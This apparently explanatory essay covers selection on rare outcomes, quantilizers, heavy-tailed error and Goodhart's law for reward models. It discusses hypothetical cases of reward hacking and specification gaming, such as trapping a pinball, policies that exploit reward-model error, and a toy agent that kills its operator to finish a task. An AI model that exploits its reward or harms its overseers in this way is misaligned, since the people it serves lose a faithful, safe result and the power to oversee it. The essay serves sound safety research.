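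We can measure a target's rarity in bits, as log2(1/P(O)). Heads on a fair coin has a rarity of one bit, and each further bit halves the probability. The mother's escape has a rarity of 8.4 bits. For a catastrophe with a default probability of one in a million, the bound on its probability given the target is about 0.1% at 10 bits and 13% at 17 bits. At 20 bits the bound passes 100%, so it no longer limits the probability.

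Each extra bit of rarity doubles the bound. If the new target is a stricter version of the old one, the catastrophe's actual probability can at most double, because the worst case is that the half of the successes removed includes none of the catastrophic ones.

### The S-shaped curve

In the sturdy building, explosions put the mother outside in 9 runs per million, no matter how strong the locks were. So each time the chance of her getting out by ordinary means halves, the odds of an explosion, given that she gets out, double.

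| Rarity of ordinary success | Rarity of the target | Explosions' posterior share |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 bits | 6.8 bits | 0.1% |
| 11.8 bits | 11.7 bits | 3% |
| 13.8 bits | 13.6 bits | 11% |
| 16.8 bits | 15.8 bits | 50% |
| 19.8 bits | 16.6 bits | 89% |
| 21.8 bits | 16.7 bits | 97% |
| 26.8 bits | 16.8 bits | 99.9% |

Plotted against the first column, the share follows an S-shaped curve. It stays negligible for a long stretch, because doubling a tiny share leaves it tiny, then climbs from 10% to 90% within 6.3 bits around the crossover point and levels off. Someone who had tried only easy requests would have little warning, because explosions go from one in a thousand successes to one in two over ten bits.

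The share of cases caused by explosions doubles with each added bit of the target's own rarity, without leveling off, until it approaches 100% at 16.8 bits. The target can't be rarer than that, because explosions alone make it at least that likely.

### When rarity is harmless

A stricter request can also rule out some of the drastic successes. If each tightening halves the ordinary successes and removes about 30% of the drastic ones, the odds of a drastic success rise by a factor of only 1.4 each time, so reaching the same odds takes about twice as many steps as it would if no drastic successes were removed. If a request removes the same fraction of both, the odds stay the same. If it removes a larger fraction of the drastic successes, as asking that the mother walk out unaided might, the drastic share falls.

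*The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) describes a game that separates these cases. An AI agent must place N Lego bricks in a row while a human operator is present. At each step, it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, or does nothing with probability almost 1/2. With probability 10^-20, it presses a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. If it does nothing at any step, it fails. Kwa then conditions on the agent placing all N bricks, as a stand-in for training that guarantees success.

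In the first version of the game, both kinds of brick are acceptable. Each brick makes the target about one bit rarer, but killing the operator doesn't make later bricks easier to place. Conditioning therefore only doubles the chance of murder at each step, from 10^-20 to 2 × 10^-20. Kwa estimates that the operator would be safe until the tower had around 10^20 bricks.

In the second version, the operator is clumsy and knocks the tower over if the agent has placed any wobbly brick. While the operator is alive, only normal bricks work, so each brick lowers the probability of a finished tower by a factor of four, or two bits. After a murder, both kinds work, and the factor is only two, or one bit. The odds of murder given a finished tower of N bricks are therefore about 4 × 10^-20 × 2^N, doubling with each added brick.

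| Bricks | Rarity of the target | Probability of murder, given a finished tower |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 bits | 0.005% |
| 60 | 120 bits | 4% |
| 65 | 129 bits | 60% |
| 70 | 134 bits | 98% |
| 75 | 139 bits | 99.9% |

A tower of 139 bricks in the first version is as rare as one of 75 bricks in the second, at 139 bits, but the probability of murder in the first version is about 3 in a billion billion. The amplification bound is the same for both towers. In both versions, it stops ruling anything out once the target's rarity passes about 61 bits, because a finished tower is then less probable by default than a murder. The first version reaches that point at 61 bricks and the second at 31.

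Kwa finds the same pattern if the operator knocks the tower over only some of the time, if the button works only on the first turn, or if the task is a maze where a shortcut that involves murder halves the route. Safety training that makes murder less likely does little to delay the problem, because the odds of murder grow exponentially with the tower's height. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, training would have to reduce the probability of murder to about 2^-1000 per step. Kwa adds that the model leaves out oversight and how a real AI would choose its plans, and considers the result more interesting than directly concerning.

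The numbers also depend on how clumsy the agent is. If it placed a normal brick 99% of the time and split the rest evenly between wobbly bricks and doing nothing, murder would become the more likely explanation only at about 8,100 bricks. A more competent agent can take on a much longer task before the drastic route becomes more likely than the ordinary one.

### One lottery number and two jackpots

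A target can be rare because it is very specific or because it lies far beyond what usually happens. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results. Suppose the chance that someone has rigged two successive draws for a particular player is one in a billion, and that such a fraud works half the time.

If the target is for the two draws to produce two results named in advance, its rarity is 47 bits. A rigged machine is no more likely than an honest one to produce those numbers, so the probability of fraud stays at one in a billion. If the target is instead for this player to win both jackpots with one ticket for each draw, an honest double win is as improbable as the two named results, but the fraud still works half the time. The odds are then about 98,000 to 1 in favor of fraud.

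But the two targets are the same if the named results are the ones on the player's tickets, so fine detail in a target is harmless only when no drastic route leads specifically to it. For targets far out in the distribution, the danger depends on how quickly the probability of ordinary success falls towards the extreme, which is determined by the shape of the tail.

### Fixing the rarity in advance

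Someone who requests an outcome usually doesn't know how rare it is. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a *quantilizer*, which fixes the rarity first and accepts whatever results are possible at that rarity. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, explains that a quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility, meaning how well the agent expects them to score, and picks one at random from the top fraction. The actions come from a reference distribution, which could, for example, weight each action by how likely a human is to take it.

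A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of actions is conditioning on the action being among the best-scoring, which has default probability q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states that this makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference distribution.

Suppose each action does some amount of harm, zero or more, that the score leaves out. The expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm. Choosing from the top fraction q of actions raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so the expected harm can't rise by more than that either. The factor is at most 10 for the top 10% and at most 100 for the top 1%. If one human trading strategy in ten million would crash the market, an agent that picks from the top 1% crashes it with probability at most 1 in 100,000, even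 if the score ignores crashes. A maximiser has no such limit, because it can turn a one-in-ten-million action into a certainty.

Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the highest expected score of any strategy that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely. It raises the probability of the best-scoring actions as far as the limit allows and never takes the others. Carey points out that many other ways of combining imitation with optimisation lack a comparable guarantee, because they choose one fixed action, and if that action is rare enough in the demonstrations, it could do any amount of hidden harm.

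MIRI's announcement answers the objection that an agent content with good-enough results might build a maximiser to get them. If people in the reference distribution rarely hand their decisions to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

### What the guarantee needs

The reference distribution must be fairly safe, because the guarantee only limits the agent's expected harm to a multiple of the distribution's own. For an agent choosing from the top 1% of actions, that multiple is 100. This may be acceptable if the expected harm is small, but if one action in 50 is catastrophic, the agent could cause a catastrophe every time.

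The hidden part of the outcome must also consist mainly of costs. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions do hidden good worth 100 points and the other half do hidden harm worth 100, so the average loss is zero. If the score ranks the harmful half higher, choosing from the top 50% loses 100 points every time, which is more than twice the average loss. Carey proves that when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating the demonstrations has any guarantee. When the harms are limited but the benefits aren't, either imitation or maximisation offers a better guarantee than quantilizing.

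*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses an agent whose reward signal is sometimes false. The agent first explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a set threshold, and stays there. The paper shows that the agent's long-run loss is close to zero when only a small fraction of states have corrupted rewards, provided that enough uncorrupted states reach the threshold. If 5 states in 1,000 are corrupt and 100 states reach the threshold, the agent picks a corrupt one at most 5% of the time. If only 10 reach it, that figure can be as high as 50%.

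Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from recordings of people playing three simple games, each with a misleading score. In one, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, although its real task was to reach the finish quickly. In another, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward. The third was video pinball, where a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. In all three games, the agents trained to maximise the score exploited it and did badly at the real task. The quantilizers did better at it.

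Choosing from the top 1% clearly beat plain imitation for the hopping robot, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, and it covers an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's agents approximated one from a limited number of recordings. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes quantilization as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

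### Choosing too strictly

Even with a safe reference distribution, q can be too large or too small. Imagine a million equally likely plans. Of these, 989,900 are mediocre, 10,000 are good and harmless, and 100 score highest by causing a catastrophe.

| Fraction chosen from | Rarity | Mediocre | Good and harmless | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 3.3 bits | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 6.6 bits | 0% | 99% | 1% |
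| Top 0.1% | 10 bits | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Top 0.01% | 13.3 bits | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The catastrophic share equals the bound in every row because every catastrophic plan scores high enough to be included. An agent that chooses from the top 10% mostly wastes its effort. Choosing from the top 1% works fairly well, but the top 0.01% contains only catastrophic plans. Without the 10,000 good plans, no value of q would give good results safely, and the fault would lie mainly with the score.

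A designer might instead let the agent choose among all plans that score within 10% of the maximum. That would exclude the mediocre plans, but it could also exclude the good ones if the catastrophic plans are the only ones that score that high.

### Does extra power always bring extra danger?

Jermyn (2022) argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its reference distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. He imagines building one from a generative model, a program that has learned to write text like people do, by generating many answers to a task and keeping the best. With a single sample, it is about as safe as a person. It is also about as unlikely to solve a hard quantum chemistry problem as to take over the world, since both are improbable in the reference distribution.

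Keeping the best of more samples makes the model more likely to write as a biologist more capable than any now alive, or as a living one on the best day of their career, but also more likely to write as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The computing power needed rises quickly, since keeping the best of 1,000 samples gains only about 10 bits of selection. Jermyn suspects that a larger model with more training would be a better use of that computing power.

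A commenter replied that quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer, and that they should be compared with stronger optimisers in cases where the reference distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter considered dangers already in the training data more important than those that filtering adds, and suggested training a second model on the filtered answers to save computing power.

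In the table above, power and danger rise together, as Jermyn says, but at very different rates. Going from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the chance of a good, harmless plan by 89 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 0.9 points. Going on to the top 0.1% makes a good plan less likely and catastrophe more likely. A quantilizer is useful only if good plans are so much more common than catastrophic ones that q can be set between the two.

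Another commenter noted that the guarantee disappears if hidden harm has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that anyone could find useful limits. The guarantee actually requires only that the average harm under the reference distribution be finite. But a disaster too rare to appear in any record can dominate that average, so Jermyn's doubt still applies to estimating it from data.

### A few bits of choice

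A quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimiser that controls only log2(1/q) bits. In a long numbered list of random samples from the reference distribution, about one entry in 1,000 belongs to the top 0.1%, so an optimiser that can choose any of the first few thousand entries will almost certainly find one. Specifying that entry's number takes only a bit or two more than the roughly 10 bits that the formula gives for q = 0.1%.

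The converse holds if any strategy that an optimiser could describe in n bits has a default probability of roughly 1 in 2^n. Random computer code roughly meets this condition, since short programs turn up by chance much more often than long ones. A 30-bit quantilizer over random code could therefore find about the best thing that a 30-bit program can do, even if it is harmful. The reasons to doubt that restricting a powerful AI's output makes it safe also apply to this kind of quantilizer.

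But the effect of those bits depends on the reference distribution. Random motor commands would leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer that sampled from them would need an extremely small q to make any coffee. If people steering the robot by joystick succeed half the time, choosing from the top 25% of their attempts always succeeds. This takes two bits of selection, and only among things a person might have done.

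### Ten choices in a row

The bound applies to a single selection, so an agent that selects repeatedly can exceed it. If the agent makes ten successive choices, each from the top 10%, a sequence of actions can become up to 10^10, or 10 billion, times as likely as it was by default. Each choice contributes 3.3 bits, for a total of 33.

Suppose traders in the reference distribution double their stake with borrowed money one day in ten, independently from day to day, and that doubling ten days in a row causes a crash. The default probability of that sequence is 1 in 10 billion. If doubling has the highest expected score every day, an agent that quantilizes each day's decision separately, picking from the top 10%, will double every day and cause the crash, even though none of its choices is unusual for a single day. An agent that picked whole ten-day plans from the top 10% would follow that sequence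 with probability at most 1 in a billion.

Ten separate choices stay within the same overall factor of 10 only if each comes from the top 79%, which leaves almost no room for optimisation. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do poorly. They do much better if each day's harm depends only on that day's action, because each day's expected harm then grows by at most a factor of 10, and so does the total.

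A more general method limits how much extra time an agent spends in any state, whatever sequence of choices led there. It assumes that unknown costs belong to states and that they average no more than 1 under the reference behaviour. The worst case puts all the cost on the state whose share of the agent's time has grown by the largest factor, and the expected cost then equals that factor. The agent therefore maximises

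expected reward − η × (largest ratio of its time in a state to the reference behaviour's time there)

where η sets how heavily the worst case counts. If human operators let a reactor overheat for one hour in 10,000, an agent that keeps the ratio below 10 lets it overheat for less than one hour in 1,000, however many choices it makes. With a finite number of states and known odds of moving between them, finding the best behaviour is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation, although that behaviour usually has to include some randomness.

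For the traders, the state has to include the size of the stake. The reference traders almost never reach the stake that follows ten doublings, so an agent that kept reaching it would receive an enormous penalty. But if harm can depend on everything the agent has done, each history must be a separate state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of choices. The method also requires knowing how often the reference behaviour reaches each state, and no trading records are long enough to measure the frequency of something that happens once in 10 billion ten-day periods.

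## When rare outcomes come from one extreme event and when from many small ones

Conditioning on a rare outcome can favour either many small events or one extreme event, depending mainly on how quickly probability falls as values become more extreme. The traders who double their stake ten days in a row cause a crash through choices that are each unremarkable, while the exploding gas main is a single violent event.

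Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, imagines a lecturer who asks 50 students for their heights and Instagram follower counts. The heights add up to about 300 feet and the followers to 1,025,000. The first total is probably due to many students being just over six feet tall, perhaps because the basketball teams are in the class. The second is probably due to one celebrity with about a million followers. Wierman calls the first pattern the *conspiracy principle* and the second the *catastrophe principle*, or the principle of a single big jump. "Catastrophe" here means one enormous value, whether or not it causes harm.

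### Two numbers with a large total

If we draw two independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keep only the pairs that add up to 10, both numbers lie between 3.6 and 6.4 in 95% of those pairs. The probability density of a pair (x, y) is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2). The exponent is −25 for (5, 5) and −50 for (10, 0), so the density at (5, 5) is e^25, or about 72 billion, times as high as at (10, 0).

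Suppose each number instead follows a power law, so that it is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x². Among pairs that add up to 100, 99 and 1 is now about 16,000 times as probable as 50 and 50. The larger number is above 95 in about 95% of these pairs. The smaller one exceeds 2 in about 27% of them, compared with 25% for a number drawn without the condition.

The table shows the rarity of reaching each total with one large number or with two numbers half that size.

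| Distribution and total | One number at least as large as the total | Two numbers, each at least half the total |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 10 | 76.8 bits | 43.5 bits |
| Power law, 100 | 13.3 bits | 22.6 bits |

Doubling a power-law number from 50 to 100 adds 2 bits of rarity, while drawing a second 50 adds 11.3. With normal numbers, drawing a second 5 adds less rarity (21.7 bits) than doubling the first from 5 to 10 (55 bits).

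A distribution has a *heavy tail* if e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive s, however small. The catastrophe principle needs a slightly stronger property. A distribution is *subexponential* if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x → ∞

When x is large, the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds x is almost exactly twice the chance that a single draw does. The definition therefore requires the total to exceed a high threshold about as often as at least one of the two draws does. For the power law above, the chance that the total exceeds the threshold is 2.09 times the chance for a single draw at a threshold of 100, and 2.01 times at 1,000. For the normal distribution, the ratio is about 710 at 5 and 100 billion at 10. The name "subexponential" refers to tails that decrease more slowly than any exponential, as Goldie and Klüppelberg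 explain in *Subexponential Distributions*.

The exponential distribution lies on the border between these two cases. Its density is proportional to e^(−x), so any two positive numbers that add up to 10 have the same joint density, and every split is equally likely.

### The least improbable way

Large deviations theory studies how fast the probability of a rare event shrinks and what the event looks like when it occurs. In *Understanding Rare but Catastrophic Events via Heavy-tailed Large Deviations*, Rhee (2019) phrases these as the questions "How rare?" and "Most likely scenario?" The theory's main idea is that a rare event tends to happen in the least improbable way. As the event becomes rarer, that way often accounts for nearly all of its probability.

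Suppose an investment fund's daily results are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million. The fund has about one chance in 3.5 million of being at least $50 million ahead after 100 days. If we condition on that outcome, its average day improves by about half a million dollars, and its best day typically rises from about $2.5 million to about $3 million. This outcome is far rarer than a gas explosion in the million fires, but it typically comes from many mildly lucky days rather than one extreme day.

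This depends on the days being independent. Suppose one fund in 10,000 trades on inside information, and this raises its average daily profit by half a million dollars. Half of those funds would reach the target. That is 50 in every million funds, compared with about 0.3 in a million that would reach it by luck. Inside information would then account for 99% of the successes, even though no single day looked unusual.

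One success can also make the next more likely. The blog post *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* estimates that if success in each field were independent, the expected number of people reaching the top in four fields, as Arnold Schwarzenegger did, would be about one hundred-billionth. The post uses this figure to argue against independence, since his bodybuilding title led to films, and his film career helped him become a governor.

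Limiting the size of any one event can change how a rare outcome is most likely to happen. Rhee considers an insurer whose claims follow a power law, so that ruin, when it happens, usually comes from one enormous claim. If a reinsurer covers the part of each claim above a fixed limit, no single claim can ruin the insurer, and in Rhee's example ruin takes three large claims. The chance of ruin falls from the order of n^(−α) to n^(−3α), where n measures the scale of the business and α how fast the tail shrinks. With n = 1,000 and α = 1, and ignoring constants, the chance falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion. If the claims have light tails, the limit makes no difference, because ruin already comes from many moderate claims.

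In *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, Cunningham (2026) uses the catastrophe principle to dispute the economist Scott Sumner's view that extreme events generally have multiple causes. One of Sumner's examples is Bob Beamon's record long jump of 1968. Cunningham replies that the 8.9-metre jump was too far from other results to look like a sum of separate normal influences, so it probably had one big cause.

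His argument applies to causes whose effects add. Wierman shows that the product of two exponentially distributed numbers is heavy-tailed, even though neither factor is. When such a product is extremely large, most likely both factors were large. A heavy-tailed outcome can therefore have several causes if they multiply each other's effects.

### A rare source with a wider spread

An unusual source can supply most of the extreme results even when the tails are light. Suppose 999 results in 1,000 come from a steady source with a standard deviation of 1, and one in 1,000 comes from an erratic source with a standard deviation of 3. Both sources produce normally distributed results with a mean of zero.

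| Target | Steady successes per million results | Erratic successes per million results | Rarity of the target | Erratic source's posterior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 22,727 | 252 | 5.4 bits | 1% |
| Above 3 | 1,349 | 159 | 9.4 bits | 11% |
| Above 4 | 32 | 91 | 13.0 bits | 74% |
| Above 5 | 0.3 | 48 | 14.3 bits | 99% |

The erratic source is no better on average than the steady one. It exceeds 5 less than 5% of the time, but the steady source does so only about three times in ten million. If the erratic source produces one result in 1,000, it supplies half of the successes at a threshold of about 3.7. That threshold rises only to about 6.7 if the source produces one result in a billion.

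The same thing can happen with Jermyn's method of generating N answers and keeping the best, if "best" means rated highest by a *reward model* (a program trained to score answers). Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that if scores are normally distributed, the top-scoring answer will eventually be wrong as N grows whenever wrong answers' scores vary more than those of correct answers, even if correct answers score higher on average.

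The highest of N normal scores is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln N). Setting this equal for correct and wrong answers gives the crossover

N* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25, then N* is e^8, or about 3,000. Generating more answers helps at first, because correct answers usually score higher, but when N is far above 3,000, the highest-scoring answer is usually wrong. The formula is an approximation that ignores how common correct answers are, and it doesn't give the exact N at which accuracy peaks.

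Yano and colleagues propose using this estimate to stop generating answers before accuracy falls. The method doesn't require knowing which answers are right, because it fits two normal curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. If wrong answers score higher on average, the method mistakes each group for the other.

### When part of the score is error

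People often can't select directly for what they want, so they select for a score that partly reflects it. The score is V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If V and X are independent standard normal variables, V is on average half the score, so it averages 5 when the score is 10. If X instead follows the power law used earlier, V averages only about 0.31 at a score of 10, 0.10 at 30, and 0.03 at 100, which is close to its overall average of zero.

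*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- **Heavy-tailed error.** If X is subexponential and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V among cases that score above a threshold returns to its default as the threshold rises. "Sufficiently lighter" means that t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero for some p greater than 1.
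- **Light-tailed error.** If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Exponential error meets neither theorem's condition. Its tail is too light for the first, and the ratio in the second stays at a fixed value above zero.

In the heavy-tailed case, extreme selection leaves V no better or worse than no selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which excessive optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

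Selecting for a high score can cause harm when the score's error is linked to the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is small, so selecting for the score pushes the true value towards zero, its minimum. In this example, the true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which light tails do not help. The true value is a standard normal number. In mediocre cases, where it lies between −1 and 1, the score has a normal error with a variance of 4. In all other cases the score is exactly right. The score is unbiased because the error averages zero at every true value. But scores above 5 come from mediocre cases more than 10,000 times as often as from cases whose true value exceeds 5. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the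 cases above it tends to zero. The mediocre cases are like the erratic source because their scores have the wider spread.

### Too good to be good news

If the measurement error has a fatter tail than the true value, a higher reading can lower the best estimate of the true value. Cunningham's example is an A/B test, in which a company tries two versions of a product on different users. A measured improvement of 2%, give or take 1%, is persuasive. With the same margin of error, an improvement of 50% suggests that someone set up the test incorrectly.

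As a made-up example, suppose true effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. Measurement error usually has the same distribution, but one test in 1,000 is faulty, and its error has a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Measured improvement | Probability that the test is faulty | Best estimate of the true improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02% | 1.0% |
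| 4% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 3% | 2.4% |
| 6% | 35% | 1.9% |
| 7% | 93% | 0.25% |
| 8% | 99.8% | 0.03% |

Small measured gains are good news, but above about 5%, each further increase is stronger evidence of a faulty test than of a better product, much as extra witnesses eventually made it less likely that the line-up was fair. Someone who ran thousands of tests and kept only those showing gains above 7% would keep mostly faulty ones.

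Cunningham gives a general condition for the reversal. If true effects are normally distributed and independent of the error, a higher reading lowers the estimate of the true effect wherever the logarithm of the readings' probability density curves upwards. He adds that real effects probably have fat tails too, so the argument requires mistakes in running the test to have even fatter tails.

### High reward close to the original model

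Developers often train language models to get high scores from a reward model while penalising them for moving away from the original model. This resembles a softer form of conditioning. The usual penalty is based on *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability after training to its probability before, averaged over the trained model's outputs.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, there are policies (ways of choosing outputs) with arbitrarily high average reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², which makes the average reward 2. The table shows two policies that make only very large rewards more likely.

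| Reward that becomes more likely | Original probability | New probability | New average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | about 22 | 0.12 bits |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 22 | 0.0002 bits |

The second policy behaves like the original model 99.999% of the time but gets about 11 times as much reward. If the true value has a light tail, a policy this close to the original can have only slightly more true value, so nearly all the extra reward is error.

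This result doesn't require error and value to be independent, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence, which might also increase the true value. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

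The policies in the table make some outputs 10,000 or 10 million times as likely. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% can make no output more than 100 times as likely. KL divergence can stay small despite the larger increases because it averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, so a huge ratio adds little if it applies to few outputs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise. The proof covers tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to a scale factor, for some positive θ. This condition allows some heavy tails but not power laws.

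They also trained a small language model on rewards that they had made heavy-tailed by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They judged the results with a stronger reward model rather than human raters. Under the KL penalty, the scores from this stronger model rose and then collapsed as training moved further from the original model. Under the Rényi penalty, the scores usually rose and then levelled off.

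Raising the scores to a power doesn't alter their order, so conditioning on the top-scoring fraction would have given the same answers before and after this change. A heavy-tailed reward can therefore distort training that averages rewards without making conditioning any worse. Developers can sometimes fix the averaging problem by compressing or capping the scores. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses.

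### What reward models' tails look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the Llama texts both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, but the researchers considered the Llama texts more relevant.

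They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. A policy that produced the best string from this search 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 19 bits. Conditioning on a high score would raise the average reward far more for the same divergence.

Later work mostly agrees that the tails look light. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined a newer reward model's scores for partial solutions to competition mathematics problems. In nine further examples, the overall distributions were lopsided and had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores fitted a normal curve. Zhang and colleagues write that common open reward models often appear roughly light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were trained on. They also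 note that reward models rate some nonsense strings extremely highly, which can produce a heavy tail once training leads to those strings.

Other researchers question the methods or how far the results extend. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a standard parametric model to the tail or check whether such a fit would stay stable under different settings. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail separately for each prompt and warns that including too many ordinary scores biases the estimate. The blog post about Schwarzenegger calls the theorem clean but points out that its evidence comes from small models.

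Sample size also limits what these measurements can rule out, because 16,000 texts reach only about 14 bits into the tail. An erratic source that produces one text in a million would probably not appear in the sample, even if it supplied most of the scores at 25 bits.

Even if the errors are light-tailed, they may not be independent of quality. In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues found that optimising too hard for a reward model's score lowered true quality, which the theorem rules out if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, perhaps because the features that earn undeserved reward also make the answers worse.

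## Where a drastic route gets its starting probability

Each drastic route in the examples so far has an assumed prior, such as one gas explosion in 10,000 fires. In practice the prior comes from the reference distribution, which could be based on physical chance, people's observed behaviour, or the probabilities given by a program trained to predict people. The same route can have a very different prior in each.

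Suppose a company asks for its warehouse to be empty by morning. Ordinary selling and carting empties it on one night in a million, while a fire always empties it. Faulty wiring burns the building down on one night in 10 million, and a clerk burns it down on purpose on one night in a billion. A predictor has studied 100,000 nights, and no clerk burned the building down on any of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the probability of an event that has not happened yet, puts the chance of a clerk doing so the next night at 1/(n + 2) after n such nights, or about 1 in 100,000.

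| Reference distribution | Prior of a fire | Fire's posterior share |
|---|---|---|
| Physical chance | 1 in 10 million | 9% |
| What clerks actually do | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| What the predictor believes clerks do | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

The request and the chance of ordinary success are the same in every row. Laplace's rule initially treats every possible rate of arson as equally likely, so a predictor that knew more about clerks would start with a lower estimate. But 100,000 nights without arson aren't enough on their own to show that the true rate is one in a billion.

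### The dispute over the burning building

Thomas Kwa, in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, says he thinks the essay is wrong because people are rescued from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them clear. The pump would therefore blow up the building only if its settings strongly favoured that over a rescue. He writes that "only wishes with very low prior probability are unsafe."

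Kwa adds that even a 99% chance of a reset would not cause an explosion that wasn't already likely. A failed run then has a 1% chance of not being reset, so no history can become more than 100 times as likely as it was by default. In the million fires, a yes-or-no request with this setting would raise the probability of an explosion from 0.01% to about 0.8%, and the mother would still be inside 77% of the time.

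He contrasts two requests. The first resets a run with 99.9% probability unless the mother is more than 100 metres away in 20 minutes, and he expects it would probably save her. The second raises the probability to 99.9999% and shortens the time to five seconds, and he accepts that it might cause something strange, such as an explosion. To meet the second request, she would have to travel at 72 kilometres an hour, which rules out every ordinary rescue. Even if an explosion would throw her that far in only one fire in 10 million, the pump would produce such an explosion about 9% of the time and otherwise leave her within 100 metres.

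Another reader objected that the essay links to a project for wording wishes to a malicious genie, and that a pump could favour whichever future moves the least matter or suits some alien set of preferences. A commenter, Richard, replied that the pump cannot actively subvert a wish because it only reruns events until the condition holds. He wrote that Yudkowsky could be wrong to claim the result is just as dangerous. He thought the danger depended on the function the user chose, and that some fairly simple function would probably make the pump reasonably safe.

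The objector agreed with the essay about how the pump works but made a stronger objection. The pump's starting probabilities come from physical chance, and they may look nothing like what a person would expect from past fires. The objector guessed that the most probable route would be the smallest movement of particles that brings about the outcome. A little extra heat in the right place might set off a chain reaction and an explosion, whereas getting the fire brigade there five minutes early would require a much less probable change.

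The table of a million fires cannot settle this, because it pools fires that began differently. Imagine 10,000 fires that look the same to the user. In 20 of them, a rescuer is already on the way and will certainly get the mother out. In the other 9,980, the physical chance of a rescue from this moment on is 1 in 10^15, and the chance of an explosion that throws her clear is 1 in 10^12. Only about one in two billion of all the escapes involves an explosion. But the pump resets only the user's own fire, and resetting it cannot put a rescuer on the road who wasn't there when the pump came on. If all 10,000 users had pumps that never failed, about 99.7% of them would see an explosion.

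Kwa agreed that the user's own expectations are not the right probabilities. He still thought his argument held unless physics had already made the mother's fate almost certain, or the building contained something likely to explode. He was unsure how much quantum randomness could affect events within five minutes.

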